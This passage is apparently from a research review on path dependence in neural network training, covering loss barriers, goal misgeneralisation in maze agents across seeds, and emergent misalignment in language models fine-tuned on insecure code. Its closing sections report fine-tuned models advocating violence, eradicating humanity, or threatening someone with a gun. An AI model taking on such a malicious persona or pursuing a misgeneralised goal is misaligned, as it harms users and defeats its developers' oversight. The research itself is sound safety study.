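In the experiment by Frankle and colleagues, the copies receive different randomness at every step after they branch. Kwok and colleagues wanted to measure the sensitivity of the training process itself, so they gave both copies the same randomness and changed one copy's weights once, at the branch point. This let them vary both the size and the timing of the change.

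Researchers trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. At the start, a change only 0.01% as large as the starting weights produced a large loss barrier between the finished networks. So did a change to a single weight that was well below the size of ordinary rounding noise. When they made the same changes about 125 steps (0.5%) into training, the barriers were much smaller. By the halfway point, only a change about 10% as large as the starting weights produced any barrier. They call the early sensitivity the *butterfly effect*, a term from chaos theory.

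This point comes earlier than the 3% mark that Frankle and colleagues found for a similar network because a single nudge disturbs a run less than thousands of steps on different data do. Kwok and colleagues ran both versions and confirmed that the single nudge produced smaller barriers.

The direction of the nudge made little difference at the start of training. Later, the networks tolerated a random nudge better than one that imitated an extra training step. Using a wider, shallower network made training more stable, as did raising the learning rate more slowly at the beginning. Combining the two helped further, but the earliest nudges still led to barriers.

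### Branching during fine-tuning

Pretrained networks are usually far more stable than untrained ones, so one might expect fine-tuning to be less sensitive the longer the pretraining lasted. Kwok and colleagues tested this on image and language networks, averaging two runs for each result:

| Pretrained network | Fine-tuning task | Effect of more pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pretrained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 | The other of the two image sets | Much more stable. From a fully pretrained network, changes of up to 1% caused almost no barrier |
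| Vision transformers with 86 to 632 million parameters | CIFAR-100 | Less stable. One version with extra training on ImageNet had barriers about ten times larger than its sibling |
| MultiBERTs, from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps | Five language tasks | Inconsistent. On two tasks, the fully pretrained network had the largest barriers |
| OLMo, a language model with a billion parameters, from checkpoints between 4 billion and 3 trillion tokens | Mathematical word problems | Less stable |

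In all four cases, earlier and larger changes produced higher barriers, so fine-tuning also has a sensitive early period. The researchers suggest that long pretraining may overfit a language model to its pretraining text and make it brittle.

### Disconnected groups of text classifiers

A barrier shows that two networks lie in different low-error regions, or *basins*, but not whether they behave differently. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Jeevesh Juneja and colleagues studied that question using the 100 copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned and tested on HANS. Juneja's team measured the error at ten intervals along the line between every pair of copies.

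They used a stricter measure than the ordinary barrier, the *convexity gap*, which is the largest barrier on any segment of the line between two networks. Suppose both networks have an error of 0.50, and along the line between them the error falls to 0.40, rises to 0.48, falls to 0.40 again and returns to 0.50. The ordinary barrier is zero because the error never exceeds 0.50, but the convexity gap is 0.08, the height of the ridge between the two valleys.

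Sorting the copies by this gap gave one group of 88 and another of 12. The sorting used only ordinary MNLI sentence pairs, on which the larger group averaged 84.4% and the smaller one 83.9%. On the HANS sentences where word overlap gives the wrong answer, the larger group averaged 30.1% and the smaller one 9.6%. The best of the 12 scored about 16% on those sentences.

Copies in the smaller group tended to do better on the HANS sentences that test the constituent shortcut, such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept". Juneja and colleagues conclude that the larger group was sensitive to grammatical units and sometimes relied on them too much, while the smaller group treated a sentence as an unordered set of words. The boundary between the groups was gradual, and copies in the larger group that lay near it behaved a little more like the smaller group.

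The same experiment gave weaker results on two other tasks, in which BERT had to recognise duplicate questions and ungrammatical sentences. On duplicate questions, the copies again split into two basins, but their behaviour differed little: the basins' average scores on a stress test with scrambled word order were 0.436 and 0.424 on a scale from 0 to 1. On grammar, 47 of 48 copies shared a basin, and the other copy did better on unfamiliar kinds of sentence.

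The researchers did not branch any runs, but their experiment also gives information about timing because they compared the duplicate-question copies at three stages of fine-tuning. Copies near the boundary sometimes drifted into the larger group, while those deep inside either group moved further in. This is evidence for two of the properties on Hebbar and Hubinger's list, that runs stay in the cluster they have entered and that the finished network can be predicted from a half-trained one. The basins also showed up in the training error alone, so a developer might notice that a run had joined an unusual group even without a stress test for it.

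Most of the separation disappeared when the researchers first trained only the new final layer, with the rest of BERT frozen, and then fine-tuned the whole network. Only a slight outlier remained. The error surface for training a single linear layer is bowl-shaped, so every run begins the second stage from nearly the same place.

### Barriers and shared rules

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, make a more general claim about barriers. They call two networks *mechanistically similar* if the same changes to the input leave both networks' performance intact. Changing the colour of a parcel's label would harm a network that follows the red rule but not one that follows the light rule, so those two networks are mechanistically different. They conjecture that if no straight low-error line joins two networks, even after allowing for symmetries such as neuron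 order, the networks are mechanistically different. They prove this only for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data.

In a test on larger networks, researchers added a small box to each CIFAR-10 image and used the box's position to indicate the class. Networks trained on these images relied on the box, while networks trained without it relied on the image itself. A curved path of low error connected the two kinds of network, but a straight one did not, even after the researchers reordered the neurons.

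They then fine-tuned box-reliant networks on 2,500 images without boxes. With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network usually stayed connected to the original and kept its old rule. In one case, where 60% of the original training images contained the box, a network fine-tuned at a medium learning rate classified 75.7% of box-free images correctly. But when they kept the box and swapped the picture for one from a random class, the network still gave the answer that the box indicated 83.4% of the time. A method that deliberately pushes the network across a barrier reduced this rate to 8.75%, about what guessing would give, and left accuracy without the box almost unchanged at 74.1%.

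This is good evidence that a rule learned early in training can survive later training. It is weaker evidence about random seeds, because the researchers produced the different rules by changing the training data. They also point out that the converse of their conjecture is false, since networks with different rules can be connected, as in the earlier parcel classifier example. A barrier may therefore indicate that two runs follow different rules, but its absence does not guarantee that they follow the same rule.

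### Reordering neurons

Reordering a network's neurons can create a barrier by itself. In 2021 Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that this explains most barriers, and that almost all independently trained networks would share one basin if their neurons were put in matching order. ResNet-50 has about $10^{55{,}109}$ possible orders, too many to check.

In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) developed the weight-matching and activation-matching methods that Kwok and colleagues later used. They also developed a third method, which adjusts the order of the neurons by training and works best but takes far more computation. They completely removed the barrier between two ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights and with different data orders. This would mean that the two runs found versions of the same solution and that path dependence was low.

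According to *BUMP* (2026), a study of the error between merged networks, the method worked only on networks that used one kind of normalisation and were 16 to 32 times wider than usual. Later work extended it to other kinds of normalisation. On ImageNet, Ainsworth and colleagues reduced the barrier but did not remove it. They also constructed a pair of solutions that no reordering can connect, although ordinary training did not produce them. The shared basin therefore depends on gradient descent favouring certain solutions, not on the network's design alone.

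Matching also failed early in training and became possible only gradually. The branching experiments show nearly the opposite, with copies that share a past becoming separated by a barrier early on. Neuron order does not seem to explain that separation. When Kwok and colleagues applied the weight-matching method to their ResNet-20 copies, the barriers did not shrink at all, which they take as a sign of real differences in function. But their networks were of ordinary width, where the method is least reliable, so a better search might still find a match.

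Juneja and colleagues tried the same kind of matching within BERT's attention heads, and it left the neurons where they were. This is unsurprising because the copies were fine-tuned from one pretrained network, which makes their neurons unlikely to change places. Neuron order is therefore unlikely to explain the two basins, though the researchers acknowledge that they may have missed a better arrangement. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) accounts for more of the symmetries that transformers have besides neuron order, and *BUMP* credits it with the first demonstration that transformers can be connected in this way. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) summarises the research as showing that straight-line connections usually fail between raw weights but often appear after accounting for symmetries.

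### Kirk's inference about large language models

In *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, Kirk (2023) uses these findings to predict how large language models behave. He treats a training process as roughly path independent if it always produces connected networks. Fine-tuned copies of BERT split into separate basins, but copies of RoBERTa and T5, two language models with much longer pretraining, seem not to. Kirk infers that long pretraining makes one set of features stand out as the most useful, so every fine-tuning run ends up using it. The largest language models are trained on most of their pretraining text only once and stop far from convergence, so he expects fine-tuning them to be path dependent, as it is for BERT.

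Kirk wrote the post in about two hours and labelled it speculative, and the evidence for several of its steps is thin. As he notes, the T5 study trained only one pair of networks for each experiment. For RoBERTa, he relies on an appendix by Juneja and colleagues, who found no clear groups and better scores on HANS, but also found that the barriers between RoBERTa copies were about as high as those between BERT copies. These results show that barriers can exist without a clean division in behaviour, but they don't show that longer pretraining removes barriers. RoBERTa's training also differed from BERT's in other ways, so the length of pretraining may not explain the difference in behaviour.

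The fine-tuning experiments by Kwok and colleagues test Kirk's explanation more directly and mostly go against it. More pretraining made OLMo less stable, and BERT less stable on two tasks. Kirk's conclusion could still be right for another reason. Kwok and colleagues measured barriers, not behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, and Feng and colleagues retrained a language model 20 times with reinforcement learning and found that its behaviour can vary widely between runs.

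## Goals learned by reinforcement learning agents across seeds

Loss barriers and test scores can show that two runs differ, but not which goals the networks learned. Reinforcement learning researchers can test this more directly by training agents in levels where two goals call for the same actions. They then move the agents to levels where the goals call for different actions and count how many agents reach each goal. Few studies have done this with enough seeds to show how much the learned goal depends on chance.

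### Ability and goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent stays competent, from a loss of ability, as when an agent gets stuck in an unfamiliar level.

To make this precise, they compare two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$ through a level:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

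One explanation of an agent's path is that the agent pursues some reward $R$. The other is that it follows a fixed rule $d$ that links each observation to a move. The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each reward or rule is beforehand. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward but the first explanation fits its paths better on average.

The researchers checked this definition on artificial paths through a grid. Paths that led to the goal's old position had a negative log-probability of 14.1 under the first explanation and 30 under the second, where lower means a better fit. Paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route had values of 72 and 69 respectively. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments, so the researchers inferred the goals of their video-game agents from behaviour. They do not claim that the agents contain a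 search process that optimises an objective.

Large variation in an agent's success across seeds is not enough to show that its goal varies. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) trained agents that receive their target as part of the input. With the same environment, network design and update rule, their success rate in evaluation ranged from about 0.26 to 0.67 across seeds. This is a large difference in ability, but an agent that fails to reach its target has not necessarily headed for another one.

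The coin game from the first section is a clearer case, since the agents crossed the levels competently and usually ignored the coin. A second team repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and got the same unintended behaviour, as expected if the data and inductive bias determine the goal. Changing the data also changed the behaviour, with Langosco and colleagues greatly reducing the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels.

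The description of the agents' goal depends on the test. They could have learned to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it in all 114 trials in which it got that far, so "move right" fits better. But the critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest value to positions just before the wall, so it had learned a different proxy for the coin from the policy, which chooses the agent's actions.

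### A red line or a yellow gem

Another of their experiments removed position as a clue. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then put it in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem, where it could match the training goal in shape or colour but not both. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the red line to reach it. They report that behaviour in all their main experiments was consistent across several random seeds.

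In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) retrained agents on this task more than 1,000 times. They first found a flaw in the original test, where the software shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before passing it to the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, this erased the red line about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. The original agent may often have gone to the gem because the line was missing from its input.

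They therefore built a simpler maze that was always 5 × 5 squares and had no dead ends. Both objects stayed visible and had pure colours. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics chip instead of 40 hours. The first agent they trained still chose the yellow gem over the red line.

They tested each agent on the same 1,000 unseen levels and measured two things:

- **Preference** is the share of levels in which the agent reaches a given object before the other one. An agent can step on an object by accident while heading for the other. To see how often, the researchers paired a yellow line with an invisible object, and the agent stepped on the invisible one about 20% of the time. They therefore treat 80% as full preference for an object.
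- **Capability** is the average number of steps the agent takes to reach either object. A trained agent takes about 4 and an agent moving at random about 96.

The paper acknowledges that its capability measure is imperfect. An agent that solves most levels in 4 steps but gets stuck in the rest could average 200 steps. It reports that this rarely happened.

### The same agents on a different test

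They then trained 100 agents to reach the yellow line, changing only the seed, which determined the starting weights and the training levels. Most agents remained capable and strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference. On their own, these results suggest that the seed made little difference to the goal.

When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same 100 agents chose the line, others still chose the gem, and most remained capable. The agents had not changed between the two tests, so the differences between seeds already existed and the first test had mostly failed to detect them. Similarly, McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT all failed on passive sentences but varied widely on subject-object swaps. Agreement between seeds on one test is weak evidence that they would agree on another.

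Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace the split to the way computers store colour. An image reaches the agent as three separate grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is full red plus full green, so on a black background the objects look like this:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
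| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible | Invisible |
| Blue line | Invisible | Invisible | Visible |

An agent can earn the same reward whether it detects the yellow line through the red or the green channel. Given a choice between the gem and a red line, an agent that relies on the green channel can detect only the gem. If the line is green, it can detect both objects and may choose the line for its familiar shape. An agent that relies on the red channel cannot detect the green line, so it goes to the gem.

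This explains the split on the green line better than the near-agreement on the red one, because agents that rely on red should have been able to detect the red line too. The researchers suspected that the textured maze backgrounds, whose colours are unevenly spread over the three channels, caused the difference. When they trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike, which supports that explanation.

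They also gave the new agents a choice between a red and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. If the channel account is right, agents that prefer green lines to red ones should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. The first preference predicted the second with an $R^2$ of 0.56, a weaker relationship than the researchers had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as if it had learned something about shape as well as colour.

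These agents may differ in perception rather than in goals, since an agent that cannot detect red will not choose a red line whatever its goal. Neither the preference score nor a definition of goals based on behaviour can distinguish the two explanations. This limits what the result implies about more abstract goals. It matters less for someone who tests one agent and then deploys a retrained copy, because either way the copy may go competently to a different object.

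### Rare outcomes among 512 runs

In the largest experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White is visible in all three channels, so the agents could solve the task in more ways. They tested every agent on 1,000 levels for each of 11 pairs of objects and searched the results for unusual behaviour.

Only one of the 512 agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable. Two others did not prefer the original white line to a yellow one and seemed to ignore the blue channel. Another did worse than random movement when both lines had a single colour, although it readily went to purple lines.

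Luck during testing can't explain the strongest of these cases, because the standard error over 1,000 levels for an agent with no real preference is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/1000} \approx 1.6$ percentage points. The experiment is good evidence that rare outcomes exist in this task. But the researchers picked out these cases after looking through 22 measurements for each agent, and one case in 512 gives only a rough idea of how common such an agent is.

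The researchers also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel carries information about the goal. They expected no misgeneralisation, but when they offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half of the agents went to each. The researchers cannot explain this split. The choice of channel cannot have caused it, so at least one other chance difference in training must affect what the agents pursue.

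They warn that their maze may be too simple for an agent to learn any meaningful generalisation, and they expect more complex vision-based agents to show a real preference between colour and shape. They consider it infeasible to repeat the experiment on the most advanced AI models. Their results show that the seed alone can change which object a capable agent pursues when the training data does not determine the choice.

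### Training levels that separate the goals

Developers can narrow the range of goals an agent might learn by including training levels in which the intended goal and the stand-in lead to different places. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how many such levels are needed. In one of their mazes, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese that is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" works almost as well as "go to the cheese".

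Suppose the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of training levels and the highest possible return in any level is 1. The average return of an agent that always goes to the corner is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training rarely finds an exact optimum, and a run that stops within 0.01 of the best average may produce this agent. The researchers prove a general version of this argument, which shows that a run can learn the wrong goal but not how often this happens.

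Ordinary training produced corner-seeking agents until about 10% of levels had the cheese outside the corner. In a second maze, where a dish marked the cheese's usual position, placing the cheese elsewhere in 1% of levels was enough to prevent the problem. Other training methods give the agent extra practice on levels where it falls furthest short of the best possible result. In the corner maze, all the methods of this kind that were tested produced cheese-seeking agents at 1%.

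The proportion of informative levels therefore has a large effect on the learned goal. Its effect on seed variance is harder to judge, because the researchers report returns averaged over seeds. An intermediate average could mean that half the runs learned to seek the cheese and half the corner, or that every run learned something in between. Their maps of single agents show that the second outcome does occur, since some agents reached the cheese in certain positions and missed it in others. But the maps cover only the first of eight seeds for each setting, so they do not show whether the other seven missed the cheese in the same positions.

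The timing of a test may also matter. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained agents with 25 seeds in a version of the corner maze without inner walls, and they describe common stages. At first an agent moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is. Later it heads for the top-left region and passes through the cheese when it can. Finally it goes straight to the cheese.

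Their explanation is a trade-off between simplicity and *regret*, the amount by which an agent's return falls short of the best possible. They analyse an idealised learner that gradually updates its beliefs about which solution is best. Suppose a simple solution has more regret than a complex one by $\delta G$, and the complex one exceeds it by $\delta\lambda$ on a measure of complexity. The learner switches to the complex solution after about $n^*$ attempts at the task, where

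$$\frac{n^*}{\ln n^*} = \frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G}$$

If the regret differs by 0.01 and the complexity by 20, the right-hand side is 2,000 and the switch comes after roughly 19,800 attempts. Halving the difference in regret would more than double that number. Real agents learn by gradient descent, and Elliott and colleagues say its exact relationship to the idealised learner is still an open question, but their experiments confirm that regret falls and estimated complexity rises at the transitions.

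If runs pass through the same stages at different speeds, two seeds tested at the same step could pursue different goals and later the same one. This would be low path dependence. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents probably do not fit this pattern, because an agent that already reaches the yellow line through one channel has little to gain from switching to another.

### Earlier goals that persist

The order of training can also affect what an agent pursues. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young trained agents in mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape. Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible goals, with one single-stage agent for each. They then trained copies of each agent further, one on each of the eight red or black objects. This produced 96 two-stage agents, for a total of 108 agents in the main analysis.

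They tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including colours and shapes that no agent had trained to reach, with 100 attempts per pair. To check whether the choices were coherent, they gave each object a score, as in chess ratings, and assumed that only the difference in scores matters:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

If A scores 200 points above B, the agent should choose A over B about 76% of the time. If B also scores 200 above C, it should choose A over C about 91% of the time. The researchers fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the more frequent choice in the rest, which they did correctly in 89.73% of cases, excluding near-ties. This figure covers a larger set of about 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

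An agent with quite simple goals could show such coherence. It would pass the test if it responded more strongly to crosses than to rings, and to red than to black. Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent followed colour. Which one an agent follows therefore seems to depend on details such as the network design and the size of the objects in the picture.

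Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted through the second. An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and it learned less about the new feature.

Brown and Young model this by treating training as a series of small adjustments to the value of each feature. In a simplified version, an object's value is the sum of its colour's value and its shape's value, and training raises both equally until the total reaches 1. Consider a red diamond and a red cross, with all values starting at 0:

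| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In the second row, the red cross has a value of 0.5 from its colour when the second stage begins, so the cross shape has less to gain. Reversing the order swaps the values of the two shapes. If the goals share no feature, the order makes no difference in this simplified version, and the researchers saw no strong order effects in such cases.

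The full model also allows for features that are easier to learn or that the network confuses with one another. Its average KL divergence from the agents' actual choices was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for uniform guessing. A version that used only the last stage did much worse, at 0.204, but one that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, at 0.153. The model's accuracy therefore comes mostly from which goals an agent trained on, and their order adds little.

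Brown and Young conclude that the values of reinforcement learning agents are path dependent. In Hebbar and Hubinger's terms, they tested sensitivity to early interventions, because they chose the first stage of training deliberately. They did not test variance across runs. They trained every agent with a single random seed and never repeated a sequence of goals, so for any one agent the effect of training history can't be separated from chance. If one agent prefers diamonds and another, trained in the reverse order, prefers crosses, a different seed alone might have produced the same contrast, as it did between gems and lines in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes.

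Brown and Young argue that their many similar training sequences partly make up for the missing seeds. This is reasonable for the average effects, since chance differences should largely cancel out over dozens of agents. However, the 96 two-stage agents are less independent than their number suggests, because each first-stage agent is the parent of eight of them. If one parent acquired an unusual preference for rings by chance, all eight descendants might inherit it. Some of the model's remaining error could also be due to chance, which no description of the training sequence would predict. Training each sequence with several seeds would show how much of the variation comes from training history and how much from chance.

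## Misaligned behaviour in language models across seeds

The maze agents of the previous section could earn the same reward in more than one way, and the seed helped determine which way they learned. Similarly, a language model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can fit the examples by learning only that behaviour or by becoming malicious in general.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. On questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model sometimes recommended violence as a way to make money or advocated eradicating humanity. They called this *emergent misalignment*. About 20% of the model's answers were misaligned on eight questions that the researchers had picked afterwards, and about 6% on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance.

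Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) proposed a mechanism in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. One feature that grew stronger, which they call the "toxic persona", activates in ordinary web text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed the behaviour. Adding it also reduced the original model's training error on every set of incorrect advice. Fine-tuning can therefore fit bad advice by strengthening a type of character learned in pretraining, which also brings out that character's other behaviour.

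### Twelve models and two seeds

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested how reliably this happens. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with between 4 and 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and separately on secure code. Each fine-tuned model then completed 240 sentences three times each. A DeepSeek model completed "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would" with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

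Another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully aligned. The effect of insecure code is the average score after training on secure code minus the average after training on insecure code. The table gives this effect for two seeds and its p-value, which is the probability of an effect at least this large if both kinds of training left the model equally aligned. The last column is the gap between the seeds.

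| Model | Parameters | Seed 100 | Seed 200 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | +3.06 (p < 0.001) | +4.42 (p < 0.001) | 1.36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | +1.02 (p < 0.001) | +1.21 (p < 0.001) | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | +0.99 (p = 0.051) | +2.06 (p < 0.001) | 1.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | +1.34 (p = 0.205) | +2.29 (p = 0.010) | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | +0.34 (p = 0.192) | +1.00 (p < 0.001) | 0.66 |
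| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 billion | +0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) | 0.70 |

Of the twelve models, two became significantly misaligned on both seeds, three on only one, and six on neither. The remaining model, Llama-3.1-8B, has a result for only one seed, on which it did not become significantly misaligned.

In the three mixed cases, a significant result on one seed and a non-significant result on the other do not show that the model's alignment depends on the seed. The p-value of 0.051 for Llama-3.1-70B means that its effect of 0.99 is about 1.95 standard errors, so the standard error is about 0.51. If the other run has the same standard error, the gap of 1.07 between the runs has a standard error of $\sqrt{2} \times 0.51 \approx 0.72$. A gap at least this large, about 1.5 standard errors, would occur by chance about one time in seven. The same calculation gives a p-value of about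 0.07 for the gap in Qwen3-30B-Base and about 0.5 for the gap in DeepSeek-V3.1-Base. The model with the largest gap in the table counts as consistent, because both of its effects are far above the threshold.

The clearest sign of a real seed difference comes from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model that counts as unaffected. Insecure code made it slightly worse than secure code did on one seed and slightly better on the other. The two effects differ by 0.70, which is 2.8 times the standard error of the difference (p ≈ 0.005). But eleven models had two seeds, and a gap this unlikely would appear by chance in about one such study in twenty. Each effect also compares two fine-tuned models, so part of the gap may come from chance in training the secure one.

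Two seeds also give very little information about how often a recipe fails. Two runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above 78%, with 95% confidence. The seven models with no significant effect could therefore still become misaligned fairly often with other seeds, and the two consistent ones could sometimes not become misaligned.

This uncertainty also affects comparisons between models. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible ($r = 0.67$), but the correlation comes mainly from a few models with about 200 billion parameters or more. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship with size in eight open models with up to 70 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets. They trained each combination with one seed and note that their error bars cover the choice of test questions but not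 the variation between training runs. As in Brown and Young's study, averaging partly makes up for the missing seeds, but the result for any one model on one dataset still comes from a single training run.

They also measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 the worst possible rate. These pairs differ in model or dataset, not only in seed. Two seeds could still differ in the same way, and comparing only their overall rates would miss it.

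### The timing of misalignment

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested checkpoints during the 40 or so steps of fine-tuning. For each run, they looked for the last checkpoint at which the insecure version was not significantly worse than the secure one. For DeepSeek-V3.1, this was step 8 on both seeds. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 on one seed, when the model had learned 97% of the coding task, and step 12 on the other, when it had learned 75%.

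A developer who found the safe stopping point on the first Qwen3-235B run and reused it on the second would have stopped 12 steps too late. The difference could be partly noise, since the method depends on when a p-value crosses 0.05, which a small fluctuation in the scores can shift by several checkpoints. The two runs may also have followed the same course at different speeds, as the cheese-seeking agents in the previous section may have, which would be compatible with low path dependence.

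The order of events is harder to explain this way. Schreiber and Goldstein tracked performance on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. In Llama-3.1-70B, truthfulness held up on seed 200 until step 32, when the model had learned 93% of the coding task. On seed 100, it held up only until step 12, when the model had learned none of the task. In DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the seeds were reversed. On seed 100, the model learned the whole task before it became less truthful. On seed 200, its truthfulness declined after step 3, when it had learned 6% of the task.

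Schreiber and Goldstein describe these as two patterns of learning. In one, a model learns something general, such as "be deceptive", and writes insecure code as a result. In the other, it learns the narrow task first and generalises only with further training. If the seed can determine which pattern occurs, stopping training early works as a safeguard on some runs but not others. However, the evidence comes from two runs of each of two models, and the researchers treat the patterns as ends of a spectrum.

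### Evidence for convergence

Other experiments suggest that fine-tuning on bad data gives much the same result whatever the training details. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. Some schedules lowered the rate smoothly, some restarted it, and others moved it up and down in cycles. They wanted to push some runs into a different solution, in which the model gave risky financial advice but stayed aligned elsewhere.

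To detect such a solution, they looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training error and a better alignment score, and recorded the largest advantage in alignment. This advantage shrank as they added more test answers. Chance alone would produce this pattern, because the largest of several noisy differences is above zero even if no real difference exists, and it shrinks as the noise does. They found no strong run with better alignment at a similar or lower training error. How far a run had reduced its training error mostly predicted how misaligned it was.

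Zhang and colleagues caution that the runs may have reached the same solution, or several solutions that all cause broad misalignment. They tested the schedules on a single model and dataset, and changing the learning-rate schedule is only one way to disturb a run. Still, the result agrees with earlier work they cite, which found that training reaches the broad solution more easily than the narrow one. If so, inductive bias rather than the seed would mostly determine which solution a run reaches.

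Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o with three seeds on each dataset. Incorrect advice in each of eight subjects, from health to car maintenance, produced a similar degree of misalignment, and correct advice produced none. Across the fine-tuned models they examined, the change in the toxic persona feature separated aligned from misaligned models perfectly. Their evidence about different kinds of misalignment is weaker because that comparison used only one seed for each dataset. In it, models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more satirical answers and had a stronger "sarcasm in fiction" feature than models trained on subtly wrong advice.

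*Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) repeated the analysis on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning them on bad medical advice. For each model, the researchers listed the 200 of about 131,000 autoencoder features that best matched the change in activations. The list included features for villains, sarcasm and psychological manipulation, and removing ten of them considerably reduced the rate of misaligned answers. The main analysis used one fine-tuning run per model. When a reader asked whether another run would give a different list, one of the researchers retrained both models with three seeds and reported that the features looked fairly stable.

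The researchers trained one autoencoder on the original model and used it for every run, so Paulo and Belrose's warning about autoencoder seeds does not apply here. However, many of the same features also grew stronger, though less so, in a model fine-tuned on good medical advice. Some of the overlap between seeds may therefore reflect what any medical fine-tuning does to the model.

Another test of path dependence is whether a run stays in the state it has entered. Emergent misalignment is easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. After they trained it on 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice, an unrelated subject, reduced the rate to 0.5%. The earlier training still left traces, since some other bad behaviours had not fully returned to normal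 after 180 steps, and the toxic persona feature remained somewhat elevated after the health advice.

All of these runs began from models that already contained the relevant features. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, took a misalignment direction from one Qwen2.5 model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% when they added a random direction. The effect is small, but it is evidence that models with the same pretraining represent misalignment in a partly shared way. The experiment did not test whether a second pretraining run would produce the same direction, and it might not, since the pretraining seed affected gender bias in the MultiBERTs.

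### An effect that changed sign

Reinforcement learning gave less stable results in an experiment from *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026). The paper studied a different safety-relevant property, whether a model's written reasoning influences its decisions. Developers who read a model's reasoning to check for bad intentions depend on this influence, and the check is of little use without it.

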